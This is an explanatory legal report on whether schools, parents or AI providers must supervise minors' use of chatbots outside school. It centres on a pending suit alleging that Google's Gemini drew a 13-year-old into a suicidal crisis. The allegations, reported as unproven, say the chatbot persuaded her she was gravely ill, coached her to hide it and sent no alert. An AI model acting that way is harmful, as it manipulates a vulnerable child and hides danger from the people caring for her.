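# Who Must Supervise Minors Using AI Outside School: The Duties of Schools, Parents and Providers

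## Background: the duty of supervision and how minors use AI outside school

A duty of supervision is a legal obligation to watch over a child and to step in to protect the child, or to protect other people from the child. Schools generally have this duty while pupils are in their charge, and parents have it at home. AI complicates that division because a child in a bedroom can have a long private conversation with a system operated by a company (the provider), sometimes through a school-issued account. Some of these systems are AI companions, built or used for sustained personal conversation, friendship or role-play. Others are AI tutors, which help a pupil learn. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can serve as either. A court could expect the school, the parents or the provider to supervise, and each has some reason to say that the task belongs to another.

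### Emma Doe v. Google

One pending lawsuit involves a school, parents and a provider. On November 2, 2026, parents in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google on behalf of their 13-year-old daughter, whom their lawyers call Emma. They allege that months of conversation with Gemini on a school-issued laptop drew her into a psychological crisis in which she planned her suicide and her funeral. Emma survived. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

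The laptop was a Chromebook, Google's low-cost machine for schools. Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on it, but she could still use Google's search engine, which includes a chatbot-like feature called AI Mode, according to the AFP report in BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). She found AI Mode in autumn 2025 and at first asked mainly about schoolwork, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a blog's detailed summary of the complaint, dates her heavy use from December and reports thousands of messages a month by March 2026. On February 13 she allegedly began a Google document titled "Funeral". The school's monitoring software flagged it on March 17, thirty-two days later.

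The warning seems to have reached the family partly by luck. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the parents' lawyers write that the parents heard from a former counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still receiving alerts because the software was misconfigured. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), describes the warning as a message from the school about "imminent danger". Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note, and Emma's father intervened. The parents say they had not known that Emma had access to Gemini. They also state in their complaint, "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind."

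The parents sued Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet, in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California. Bot Mutiny counts eight causes of action. Two are for strict product liability, based on defective design and failure to warn, and three are for negligence. The others are fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a breach of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. The parents want damages and a court order against Google. Google then used its right as a defendant to move the case from state court to federal court, a step called removal. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* dates the removal to Wednesday, November 4, the day the lawyers announced the suit.

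A Google spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google maintains that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. It also points to its work with medical professionals and academic experts on features that direct young users to urgent support, 凤凰网 reported. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma had been able to keep going back and that the safeguards were "obviously insufficient".

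The school is not a defendant, but it had much of the practical control. It handed out the laptop, decided which apps to block, and ran the only system that raised an alarm. Emma was at home with her parents in the evenings, when their lawyers say many of the conversations took place, but her parents did not know what they needed to watch. Google operated Gemini and processed every message, but its position in related disputes is that schools are in charge. When parents from eight states brought a separate class action on December 1, 2026, Google responded that it gives educators control over classroom technology, including the power to manage access, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

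How much control a school had is disputed. School administrators complained to the New York Times that Google's system did not let them disable AI Mode. Los Angeles did disable it on students' devices, but not until the start of the following school year, after the events in Emma's case.

### Negligence, and the difference between harming and failing to protect

Most claims about supervision are claims in negligence. The person suing must prove four elements:

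- *Duty.* The defendant owed this person a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harm to a particular person or class of people.
- *Breach.* The defendant took less care than a reasonable person, school or company would have taken in the same position.
- *Causation.* The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is the kind of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place.
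- *Damage.* The person suffered a loss that the law compensates.

All four will probably be contested in a case like Emma's. Damage looks the simplest, since her parents took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation and she now has weekly therapy. But American courts compensate purely emotional injury under narrower rules than physical injury, and those rules may apply to a child who was not physically hurt. Causation is harder. The parents say that Emma had no history of mental illness and that Gemini caused the crisis, while a defendant can answer that she was already in distress and went looking for someone to talk to. General research does not show which account is right, so a court would need evidence about Emma and her conversations with Gemini. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that students who turn to AI in emotional distress report poorer mental health and more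 past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its vice president of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data do not show which leads to which. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in the same report that preliminary data suggest an influence in both directions.

Liability for failing to supervise a minor depends mostly on whether the defendant owed a duty of care. People whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe reasonable care to those at risk, but the common law imposes no general duty to protect someone from a danger one did not create. In most American states, an adult stranger who watches a child wander toward a river is not liable for doing nothing, even if stopping the child would take no effort. Failure to supervise is usually this second kind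 of case, because the danger comes from another source and the complaint is that the defendant did not step in.

Emma's parents make both kinds of allegation. They accuse Google of creating the danger when they say that Gemini persuaded their daughter that she was gravely ill and coached her to hide it, and the ordinary duty would apply to that allegation. They also say that Google sent no alert, which sounds more like a failure to protect, so they would need a further reason why Google had to act. Lawyers for injured children therefore have a strong incentive to describe a missing alert as a design defect, so that it counts as creating the danger. How far a provider has any duty resembling supervision may depend on whether courts accept that description.

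The common law recognises two main reasons for requiring a bystander to act. One is a special relationship, which obliges one party to protect the other and not merely to avoid harming them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential statement of American law by the American Law Institute, lists several such relationships, including those of a school with its students and a custodian with the people in its custody. Custody here means actual charge of a child at a given time and place, so a school's duty may be quite different in the evening than during the school day. The list does not include the relationship between an online service and its users, though courts can add to it.

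The other reason is an assumption of responsibility, which American courts more often call an undertaking. A party that had no duty to protect someone can acquire one by taking on the job. The Restatement applies this rule to anyone who provides a service that they know or should know will reduce another person's risk of physical harm. They must perform it with reasonable care if carelessness would leave that person in more danger than having no service, or if that person or someone else relies on it. The rule matters for every party that installs a safety tool. If a school buys software to look for signs of self-harm and tells parents so, the parents may watch less closely themselves. If the alerts then go to a counselor who left nine months ago, the parents have at least the start of an argument that they relied on the school. Emma's parents have not made that argument against the school,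 and in her case the alert did get through.

Even where a duty exists, its holder rarely has to guard against every danger. Courts ask whether the holder had notice, meaning that it knew of a specific danger or of facts that would lead a reasonable person to discover it. A provider whose servers process thousands of messages about suicide possesses those facts in some sense, but it is unsettled whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed.

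### Protecting the child and protecting others from the child

The law distinguishes between supervising a child to keep the child safe and supervising a child to keep other people safe, as when a parent has to stop a teenager from throwing stones at cars. An adult may owe both duties at once, but they differ in who can sue and what danger the adult should have foreseen. When an injured stranger sues, courts ask what the parents knew about the child's tendency to hurt people and whether they had the chance to control it. A child's own claim depends on what the adult knew about the child's vulnerability.

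German law can hold parents to a stricter test when their child injures someone else than when the child is injured. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, when a minor unlawfully injures a third party, the law presumes that whoever had to supervise the minor failed to do so. Parents escape liability by proving that they supervised adequately or that the damage would have happened anyway. When the injured person is their own child, that presumption does not apply, and section 1664 requires parents to take only the care they usually take in their own affairs.

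Readers often mistake a case about one purpose of supervision for authority on the other. Suppose a court holds that parents need not inspect a well-behaved teenager's computer merely because the teenager might infringe someone's copyright. That holding concerns strangers with a financial interest and a child who has given no cause for suspicion, so it is weak authority on whether parents who have noticed that their daughter no longer sleeps should find out whom or what she is talking to at night. Likewise, a school's strong duty to protect its pupils does not make it answerable to everyone a pupil might injure. Emma's case concerns only the protection of the child. A chatbot conversation in which a pupil plans to hurt a classmate would raise the second purpose, protecting others, and possibly both.

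### Three settings

Minors reach AI at home by three main routes, and the parties' practical power differs in each.

| Setting | Who chose the system | Who administers the account | Who can read the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School account used at home | The school, though the provider may add features later | The school, within the settings the provider offers | The pupil and the provider; access for schools and parents varies and is in dispute |
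| General chatbot on a personal account | The child or the family | The child, or partly a parent through a linked account | The child and the provider; a parent who has the device or the password |
| Companion app | Usually the child | Usually the child, under whatever age the child gave | The child and the provider; a parent who has the device or the password |

Schools issue and administer school accounts, so when a child uses one at home in the evening, the parents have charge of the child but the school still controls the settings. The family did not choose the system and often cannot refuse it, because homework depends on it. Google's operating system ran on 58 percent of the devices shipped to American schools last year, according to figures from the research firm Futuresource cited in Love (2026), *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*. In a separate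 privacy suit over student data, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent because it had the schools' consent, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The company changed its default settings for school accounts in the week of Emma's suit.

The sharpest factual dispute in this setting is over who can read a student's conversations with an AI. Emma's parents allege that Google gives ordinary consumers complete transcripts of their AI conversations but suppresses those transcripts for student accounts, so that neither the school nor the family can see them. The monitoring software flagged a document that Emma wrote, and her mother, once logged in, could watch that document as it grew. If the parents are right, the software could not have flagged the months of conversation that came before the document, because only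 Google could see them.

When a minor uses a general chatbot on a personal account, the school has almost no role. A parent may have set up the account or may never have heard of it. Some providers offer linked accounts, which connect a child's account to a parent's so that the parent can change settings or receive alerts, but someone has to create the link. In the best-known lawsuit in this setting, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

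Parents have the least information about their children's use of companion apps. The child usually finds the app alone and has social reasons to keep it private, and there is no homework to explain the time spent. BNN Bloomberg reported that Character.AI, whose users talk with AI characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits by families of teenagers. Settlements don't produce rulings, so these cases do little to clarify who had to supervise. This setting also overlaps with the previous one, because a child who confides in a general chatbot every night is using it as a companion, whatever its maker intended.

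### How many minors use AI, and how many parents know

Minors in the United States now commonly use AI outside school. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their media habits. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65 percent had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time. Forty-seven percent of teenagers and 26 percent of those aged 9 to 12 did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots require users to be 13 or older, yet 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 55 percent of 11-year-olds had used one. A provider's minimum age therefore often fails to keep young children out.

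The JED Foundation surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90 percent had used a chatbot, a higher figure than Common Sense Media's. The numbers need not conflict, because the surveys drew on different samples and Common Sense Media's figure covers only free time. JED's findings on why students use AI are more useful for supervision. Nearly two-thirds used it both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to OPB. An adult who approves a chatbot for homework has therefore often approved the other use without knowing it. Emma allegedly began with study questions and moved on to family and psychological troubles.

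The best figures on parents come from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in September and October 2025. The teenagers' main uses of chatbots included searching for information (57 percent) and getting help with schoolwork (54 percent), according to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) reports that about three in ten used chatbots daily. Pew's companion report, *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), gives the parents' answers. Only 51 percent of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, while 64 percent of the teenagers said that they did. About three in ten parents were unsure, and roughly four in ten had never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

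About six in ten parents would accept their children using a chatbot for schoolwork, but only 18 percent would accept it for emotional support or advice. That share rises to three in ten in lower-income households. Children may not observe the distinction their parents make between these uses. McClain and colleagues also found that parents with household incomes under $30,000 were less likely than those in higher-income households to have talked with their teenager about chatbots (43 percent against 56 percent).

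These figures probably overstate how much parents know for the purposes of supervision. A parent who correctly says that their teenager uses chatbots may be thinking only of a chatbot checking an essay on the family computer. Pew asked parents about their teenager's use, their discussions with the teenager and the purposes they would accept, but not whether they had ever read a chatbot conversation.

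## When a school's duty follows a pupil home

Under American law, a school's duty to protect its pupils depends on custody, and it generally ends once a pupil has safely left the school's care. The law therefore gives little support to parents who assume that the school is watching their child's chatbot conversations at home, even on a laptop that the school supplied. Public schools in many states also have immunity from suit, so a family can lose even if the school was careless.

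### The custody rule and the Deer Valley decision

Under the custody rule, courts expect a school to stand in for parents during the school day, when children are away from their parents and teachers can spot and remove dangers that parents cannot. New York's highest court held in *Pratt v. Robinson* (1976) that the duty lasts only as long as the school's physical custody and control. Courts in Missouri and Utah agree. In the Utah case, a car struck a young pupil in a crosswalk next to his school as he cycled to a school conference. The school owed him no duty because he was not yet in its custody.

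Arizona's Supreme Court worked through the rule in detail in *Diannah Dinsmoor v. City of Phoenix* (Vice Chief Justice Timmer, 2021), a case about the Deer Valley Unified School District. Two high-school students, Matthew and Ana, were dating. Matthew had once shoved and shaken a former girlfriend, Raven, at school, and in March 2014 he sent Ana text messages that seemed to threaten Raven. The vice principal made a safety plan for Raven, which included moving her out of Matthew's classes, informing her mother and having a security monitor walk her to the bus. She made no plan for Ana, who said she did not feel threatened. The next day Ana told the vice principal and the school's safety officer that she was going to meet Matthew after school. The officer warned her that it "was not a good idea", but neither adult did anything more. Matthew killed Ana at a friend's home that day and then killed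 himself.

Ana's mother argued that the school owed a duty because it learned of the danger while Ana was on campus. The district replied that its duty covered only pupils endangered at school during school hours, or at school events elsewhere. Timmer adopted neither position. She reasoned that a school owes a duty because it is a custodian, a landowner and a partial substitute for parents, and that it fills those roles only while it supervises pupils and their surroundings. The duty therefore depends on when the danger arose. If a "known and tangible risk" endangers a pupil in the school's custody, the school must act on it, even if the injury would happen later and somewhere else.

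For that reason Timmer declined to rule that a school's duty always ends at the school gate. She cited an earlier Arizona case in which a district that had put a bus stop on a busy street owed a duty to a seven-year-old injured walking home from it. She also cited a California case in which a teacher kept pupils late, the crossing guard went home, and a car hit one of the pupils. Her own examples of the exception were a gunman or a tornado in the neighborhood when school let out. Ana's case did not fit the exception, because nothing suggested that Matthew was a threat to Ana herself before she left school to meet him.

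Four years later the same court kept the exception narrow. A car severely injured a 14-year-old who was crossing a busy road outside a crosswalk to reach his high school. Staff knew that pupils often crossed there from a dirt lot where parents dropped them off, and had done nothing about it. In *Phoenix Union High School District No. 210 v. Sinclair*, Timmer (2025) held that this knowledge did not create a duty. The district did not control the road or the lot and had no authority to install safety features on the street. Timmer added that the result might have been different if the school had directed parents to use the lot.

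Stefan Oakley, commenting on the Deer Valley decision in the Arizona State Law Journal, expected many later cases to depend on what "custody and control" means in practice. AI makes the phrase harder to apply because a pupil can start a conversation in a classroom and continue it in bed. A family could argue that the danger arose at school and continued at home. But the Arizona test would probably require the family to show that the school knew of a danger to this particular pupil during the school day. Knowing only that pupils in general talk to chatbots at night seems closer to the staff's knowledge of the jaywalking.

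Maryland's highest court departed from the custody rule in a suicide case, *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County* (1991). Friends of a 13-year-old had told school counselors that she was talking about killing herself. The counselors questioned her, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. She died away from school. The court held that counselors who have notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. Many courts elsewhere have not gone so far. Under *Eisel*, a counselor who read a pupil's suicide note in a school document would have much the same notice as the Maryland counselors, wherever the pupil had written it.

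English law reaches a similar position through the standard of reasonable care. In *Bradford-Smart v West Sussex County Council* (2002), other children had bullied a girl on the bus and on the estate where she lived, and she argued that her school should have stopped them. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim, holding that a school has no general duty to police its pupils after they leave its charge, a task that falls mainly to parents and, where there is a crime, to the police. It accepted that a school might occasionally breach its duty by failing to use its powers against a pupil who harms another pupil outside school. Head teachers in England also have a statutory power to discipline pupils for some conduct off the premises, but they are not obliged to use it every time.

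The bullies in *Bradford-Smart* were other children, and a school might discipline some of them, but it has no such authority over an AI companion that a pupil has found on their own. In practice, it can only block the system on school devices, warn the parents, and talk to the pupil.

### No duty, and a duty with immunity

In the Arizona cases, the families lost because the school owed no duty, which negligence requires. Many American claims against public schools fail instead because the school is immune. An immune school may have owed the child a duty and breached it, but the legislature has barred the family from recovering damages.

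Private schools usually cannot use an immunity written for public bodies, so a private school and a public school can face different results for the same mistake. Judges also decide immunity by reading the exceptions in a statute, some of which have little to do with how careless the school was. Because a school can raise immunity at the start of a case, the family may lose before it can obtain the school's records. An immunity ruling gives schools a defense but does not establish what reasonable care would have required.

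Immunity also gives families a reason to sue someone other than the school district. A private company does not share a district's immunity merely because it sells to schools. That may be one reason Emma's parents sued only the company in *Emma Doe v. Google*.

### California Education Code section 44808

Under section 44808 of California's Education Code, no public school district or employee is "in any way liable for the conduct or safety of any pupil" who is off school property. A district can be liable, however, if it has undertaken to transport the pupil, has undertaken a school-sponsored activity off the premises, has "otherwise specifically assumed" responsibility, or "has failed to exercise reasonable care under the circumstances". Under the section's second paragraph, a district that has made a specific undertaking is responsible only while the pupil is, or should be, under an employee's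 "immediate and direct supervision".

The last exception is the hardest to interpret. Read on its own, it would remove the immunity whenever a school failed to take "reasonable care", so the immunity would protect only careful schools, which would not be liable anyway. The California Supreme Court seemed to lean toward this broad reading in *Hoyem v. Manhattan Beach City School District* (1978), when it let a claim proceed over a pupil who slipped away from school and was hit by a motorcycle. Most later appeal courts have read the exception more narrowly, so that "reasonable care" refers only to care during one of the listed undertakings.

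In *LeRoy v. Yarboi* (2021), the California Court of Appeal applied the narrower reading to a suicide at home. Kennedy LeRoy, a 15-year-old with Tourette's syndrome and other conditions, was bullied by classmates in every cooking class. In March 2015 he told administrators that he "couldn't take it anymore". The assistant principal had the boy Kennedy named sign an agreement to stay away from him, referred Kennedy to the school psychologist and telephoned his father. Kennedy died two days after the school year ended. His parents argued that the school's poor response to the bullying led to his death. The court held that the school and its administrators were immune "even if they breached a duty they owed him", because Kennedy was at home on vacation and no employee was or should have been supervising him.

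A much larger claim failed on the same ground in 2025. A mother had hired a playground worker from the Los Angeles school district to babysit her six-year-old son over the winter break, and the worker killed him. FindLaw's *Kenya Taylor v. Los Angeles Unified School District* records that a jury awarded her $30 million and put 90 percent of the fault on the district for careless hiring and supervision. The appeal court reversed the whole award. Justice Adams distinguished *Hoyem* because the school there had been careless with the pupil himself on its premises, whereas the Los Angeles district's alleged carelessness concerned an employee. That reasoning leaves open claims by families who can point to a specific mistake in handling their own child at school.

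The parents of Therese Caguin, aged 11, tried to hold her school district liable after she died at her father's home during the winter break in 2023. She had told staff at her school in Vallejo that she was thinking of suicide, and other pupils had allegedly bullied her for months. The trial judge let the case go ahead, but the appeal court ordered judgment for the district on three of the four claims. According to Legal Newsline, the parents relied partly on emails with Therese outside school hours. Justice Jason Clay answered that they had cited no authority for treating such emails as a specific assumption of responsibility. Even if the emails did count, the district was not directly supervising Therese when she died.

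The fourth claim, over what Therese suffered before her death, was allowed to proceed. It was a survival claim, meaning one that belonged to her and passed to her family when she died. Justia's *Articles Posted in California Courts of Appeal* explains that the immunity did not cover harm she allegedly suffered on campus, where the district was supposed to be supervising her. A district can therefore owe damages for a child's suffering at school but not for the death at home that allegedly resulted from it. Those damages can still be substantial. Justia also describes a $1 million verdict, upheld on appeal, against the El Segundo district, whose staff had repeatedly failed to deal with the bullying of a middle-school pupil, including abuse on social media.

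California's appeal courts may no longer agree on when a district is liable for harm off campus. Horvitz & Levy's *Vallejo City Unified School District v. Superior Court* (2026), a summary by the district's lawyers, describes the holding as a test of whether the district was or should have been supervising the pupil "at the time of the harm". In July 2026 another appeal court looked instead at where the school had been negligent, holding that a district may be liable for harm off campus if the plaintiff can identify a negligent act on school property that led to it, according to California Courts Newsroom's *School-District Immunity Turns on Location of Negligent Act* (2026). That summary does not name the case, but the court and date match the California Court of Appeal's *Victor Valley Union High Sch. Dist. v. Superior Court* (2026). The ruling came from the same division that had decided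 *LeRoy*.

When California's appeal courts conflict, trial judges may choose which to follow until the state's Supreme Court settles the point. That choice could decide a claim about AI. Suppose a counselor at school dismisses an alert about a pupil's suicidal messages, and the pupil comes to harm at home that night. The district would almost certainly be immune under the Vallejo test, but under the July 2026 test it might have to defend what the counselor did.

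### The Cleveland case

An Ohio case is closer than any of these to that of a pupil using AI on a school laptop. Yaniel Rivera, an 11-year-old on the autism spectrum, attended school in the Cleveland Metropolitan School District, which had issued him a computer. He died by suicide at home in March 2022. His father, Victor Soler, alleged that Yaniel was watching harmful videos on that computer when he died.

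Soler sued the district in March 2024, relying heavily on its own rules. He alleged that the district had to have an internet safety policy with technology that would block or filter obscene or harmful material. It also had to monitor what pupils did online and teach them how to behave there. It managed Yaniel's computer and could enforce its policies on it, yet the videos got through. Soler alleged that the district had knowingly departed from its policy, and he called its conduct willful and wanton. The district asked the trial court to dismiss the case on grounds of immunity. The court refused, but the appeal court reversed that decision in June 2025.

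Judge Ryan (2025), in *Soler v. Cleveland Metro. School Dist*, set out Ohio's method, which has three steps:

1. A public body such as a school district is generally immune from claims for damages.
2. The family must show that one of the exceptions in the statute applies.
3. If one does, the district can still try to restore its immunity by proving a further defense.

Soler's case failed at the second step. The exception he relied on covers injuries that employees negligently cause on the grounds of public buildings and that are "due to physical defects" there, so he needed both a physical defect and an injury on school grounds.

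On the first requirement, Ryan noted that Soler had not alleged in his complaint that the software was defective. Soler had even stated that nobody had removed, damaged or altered the filters. This was partly a drafting problem that another family could avoid. But Ryan also held that misusing filtering software, or failing to monitor it, is not a physical defect in any case. He relied on dictionary definitions of "physical" as having a material existence that people can perceive with their senses, and on an earlier Ohio case, *Fried*. In that case, a girl was abducted and murdered on her way to school, and her family claimed that the school's system for telling parents about absences had malfunctioned. The court refused to treat a faulty notification system as a physical defect. It reasoned that schools now depend so much on technology that the legislature could not have meant the exception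 to cover it.

Soler's claim also failed because of where the injury happened. On appeal he argued that any fault in the filtering probably occurred on school property, where the district kept its servers. Ryan answered that Soler had not pleaded this either, and that under Ohio precedent the injury itself must happen on school grounds. Yaniel died at home. This second ground is harder for other families to overcome, because it would defeat a claim about a pupil's evening use of a school laptop even if a court accepted that software can have a physical defect.

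The official summary, Court News Ohio's *Eighth District*, calls the Cleveland schools "not responsible" for the death in its headline, which goes further than the ruling. The judges decided that Ohio's immunity statute barred a claim for damages against the district. They did not decide whether the district owed Yaniel a duty of care at home, whether its filtering was careless, or whether the videos contributed to his death.

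The Supreme Court of Ohio has since made the exception harder to use. In *Hoskins v. Cleveland* (2026), a case about a drowning at a city pool, it held that choosing one lifeguard chair over another is not a physical defect. Justice Shanahan (2026) wrote a similar opinion three months later about the choice of a locker-room bench. A district that picked a weak filter could argue that it too had only chosen one product over another. Families had one better precedent, in which three justices reasoned that missing safety equipment in a school science classroom could be a physical defect. A missing filter is arguably missing safety equipment. But in *Hoskins* the chief justice urged her colleagues to overrule that precedent, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Finds Uncomfortable Lifeguard Chair Is Not Physical Defect*.

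### What schools must filter and monitor

Soler's list of the district's duties closely matches the requirements of the federal Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, which applies to schools that accept federal discounts on internet access. These schools must certify that they have an internet safety policy, monitor minors' online activity, and run a filter whenever minors use the school's computers. Congress later required them to teach pupils about appropriate online behavior, including on social networks and in chat rooms.

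The filtering duty covers only visual depictions that are obscene, child pornography or harmful to minors, and the Act defines "harmful to minors" in sexual terms. A chatbot's written replies are not visual depictions, so a school could meet the federal filtering standard while its pupils discuss suicide with a chatbot at night. The monitoring duty is not limited to images, but the Act does not specify how a school should monitor, and Congress expressly declined to require schools to track the internet use of any identifiable person.

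The Act probably applies at home, because its filtering requirement covers the school's computers rather than its buildings. In 2021, when the Federal Communications Commission paid for devices and connections for pupils studying at home, it took the view that the requirements apply to school-owned computers off campus if the school receives federal support for internet access. A school that knowingly fails to comply may have to repay its discounts, but the Act has no provision for a family to claim damages. A family could still cite the Act as evidence of what a careful school does, but only if it already had a negligence claim.

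England asks more of its schools through *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the Department for Education's statutory safeguarding guidance, which schools must take into account and should follow unless they have good reason not to. Governing bodies should have "appropriate filtering and monitoring systems" and review whether they work. They should consider the risks of harmful content of every kind, including text from a chatbot, and of harmful contact, conduct and commerce. The 2025 edition also referred schools to the department's safety expectations for generative AI products. Under the department's accompanying standards, filtering should cover all school-owned devices and any device on the school's network.

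For pupils' internet use at home, the guidance relies mainly on communication with parents. It says schools should help parents understand what systems they use to filter and monitor, and what they are asking children to do online, including which sites the children will need. Parents who have that information know which evening hours the school is not covering. A pupil cannot recover damages for a breach of the guidance alone and must still prove negligence. But England has no equivalent of section 44808 or Ohio's statute, so an English court would have to consider whether the school took reasonable care.

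### Three possible bridges from school to home

A family arguing that a school's duty extends into the evening could point out that the school owns the device, requires pupils to use a tool for homework, or monitors activity at night. None of the decisions discussed here treats any of these facts as enough on its own.

The most direct test of ownership was the Cleveland case. The district owned, managed and filtered Yaniel's computer, and the family still lost. Since the court ruled only on immunity, the decision does not settle whether ownership could create a duty in a state with weaker immunity or at a private school. The Arizona cases offer some support for arguing that it could. Timmer stressed that the Phoenix district neither controlled the road nor had authority to make it safer, whereas a school that issues a laptop usually controls at least some of its settings. She also approved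 the bus stop decision, in which the district's own choice had put the child in danger. But the Arizona test depends on whether the school has custody of the pupil, and a school can control a laptop without controlling the child using it. A better argument may be that a school which gives a child a badly configured device has itself created a danger. That claim would rest on the ordinary duty not to cause harm and would not require custody.

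Compulsory homework looks like a promising basis for a school duty at home because the family cannot easily refuse it. Timmer's remark about directing parents to the dirt lot suggests that a school's instructions can matter even where the danger lies off its premises. Justia describes a California decision that supports the same view. A school district had sent fifth-graders to a four-day science camp, where a night monitor employed by the county allegedly assaulted a girl. The district claimed immunity, partly because its own teachers were only on call overnight. The appeal court held that the camp was part of the required science curriculum, so the district had not shown that a statutory waiver for field trips protected it. The district had also failed to show that none of its employees should have been supervising directly.

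The children at that camp were away from their parents, but pupils doing homework usually are not. It would be hard to argue that a teacher should directly supervise an essay at nine in the evening. California courts have also refused to hold a district liable for a death at a summer camp that it had only encouraged a student to attend. The case for a duty to supervise is stronger for a live online lesson, because a teacher is present and the lesson could count as a school-sponsored activity off the premises. The exceptions listed in section 44808 do have some force. In the California Court of Appeal's *Brinsmead v. Elk Grove Unified School District* (2023), a school-transport case, the parents had alleged enough to get past the immunity at the first stage. But the section lists transport by name, and it does not list homework.

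Monitoring at night fits most naturally into the law on assumption of responsibility. Arizona's Supreme Court held in 1990 that a school district that had voluntarily established a marked crosswalk owed a duty of reasonable care to the people who used it. A district that voluntarily scans pupils' documents around the clock, and tells parents so, has arguably done something similar. In the Vallejo decision, the nearest authority against this argument, emailing a vulnerable pupil outside school hours did not amount to a specific assumption of responsibility, so automatic scanning is unlikely to. Even if it did, software that flags words in a document would have to count as immediate and direct supervision by an employee, which is a difficult reading of section 44808. In Ohio, *Fried* would be an obstacle to a claim that the alert system had failed.

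Legislators have not treated monitoring as a commitment to protect pupils at home either. A law Ohio passed in 2024 limits how far districts may monitor pupils on school-issued devices, with exceptions that include preventing or responding to a threat to life or safety. That exception lets a district monitor a device when a child is in danger but does not require it to have staff monitoring at night.

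## What parents must do about a child's use of AI

In most of the United States, parents are more likely to owe damages to a stranger their child has hurt than to the child for careless supervision. A parent who knows their child is about to injure someone, and who can prevent it, has a duty to the potential victim. But a child harmed after months of conversation with a chatbot usually cannot sue the parents for failing to notice. Still, child-protection agencies can intervene and prosecutors can bring charges if parents ignore a serious danger to their child.

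### Liability to people the child injures

The main American rule is section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the Restatement (Third). Under section 316, a parent must use reasonable care to prevent a minor child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm to them. The duty arises only if two conditions hold:

- The parent knows, or has reason to know, that they are able to control the child.
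- The parent knows, or should know, that control is necessary and that there is an opportunity for it.

Under this rule, parents are liable for their own carelessness, not merely for being the parents of a child who did wrong. California follows section 316, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability*. In the Montana Supreme Court case *Crisafulli v. Bass*, the plaintiff argued that only three state supreme courts had declined to follow the section in the previous two decades.

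Courts read the second condition strictly, as the Illinois Appellate Court did in *Lott v. Strang* (2000). A teenager, allegedly drunk, drove across the centerline and injured a mother and her son. The two argued that the teenager's parents should have taken away his car keys because he had hit a deputy sheriff's car a year earlier. The majority held that one earlier accident did not give the parents notice that this collision was likely. It added that section 316 applies when a parent can step in immediately to prevent foreseeable harm, and does not require parents to regulate a child's behavior "on an ongoing basis".

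The majority contrasted the driver's case with an earlier one, in which a mother took her three-year-old to the bank where she worked. He pushed a silent alarm button and the police came. Six days later a colleague warned her to keep him away from the button, but he pushed it again, and a police officer was injured while responding. The mother knew exactly what her son might do and was close enough to stop him, so the officer's claim could go ahead. A parent who knows only that a teenager spends hours with a chatbot is more like the driver's parents.

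Presiding Justice Cook, dissenting in *Lott*, objected that the majority had ended the claim before anyone could find out what the parents knew about their son's driving and drinking. The same problem could arise with AI, since the best evidence of what parents knew may be in their own messages, which an injured stranger cannot obtain before the case is under way.

### Why a child can seldom sue a parent

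The doctrine of parental immunity prevents children from suing their parents for some or all civil wrongs. It began in 1891, when Mississippi's Supreme Court refused to let a daughter sue her mother for allegedly having her falsely imprisoned in an asylum. Courts in all but eight of the other states adopted some form of the doctrine, according to a judgment quoted in *The Tort Duty of Parents to Protect Minor Children* (Johnson and Hargrove, 2006).

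Judges then began to make exceptions to parental immunity. In *Gibson v. Gibson* (1971), the California Supreme Court noted that its early decision had rested only on the threat of family discord, and that it had since allowed claims by legally independent minors and claims for willful or malicious wrongs. The court then abandoned the immunity altogether and asked instead what a reasonable parent would have done.

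Arizona abolished parental immunity in 1995 in a case about supervision. A boy named Christopher nearly drowned in a swimming pool and suffered permanent brain damage. His father sued the mother on his behalf, and the family's home insurer defended her, according to PastPaperHero's *Broadbent ex rel. Broadbent v. Broadbent*. The insurance helps explain why a family would bring such a case, since the insurer might pay damages that cover the child's care. But Johnson and Hargrove point out that some policies exclude injuries to family members, which discourages these claims even where the law permits them.

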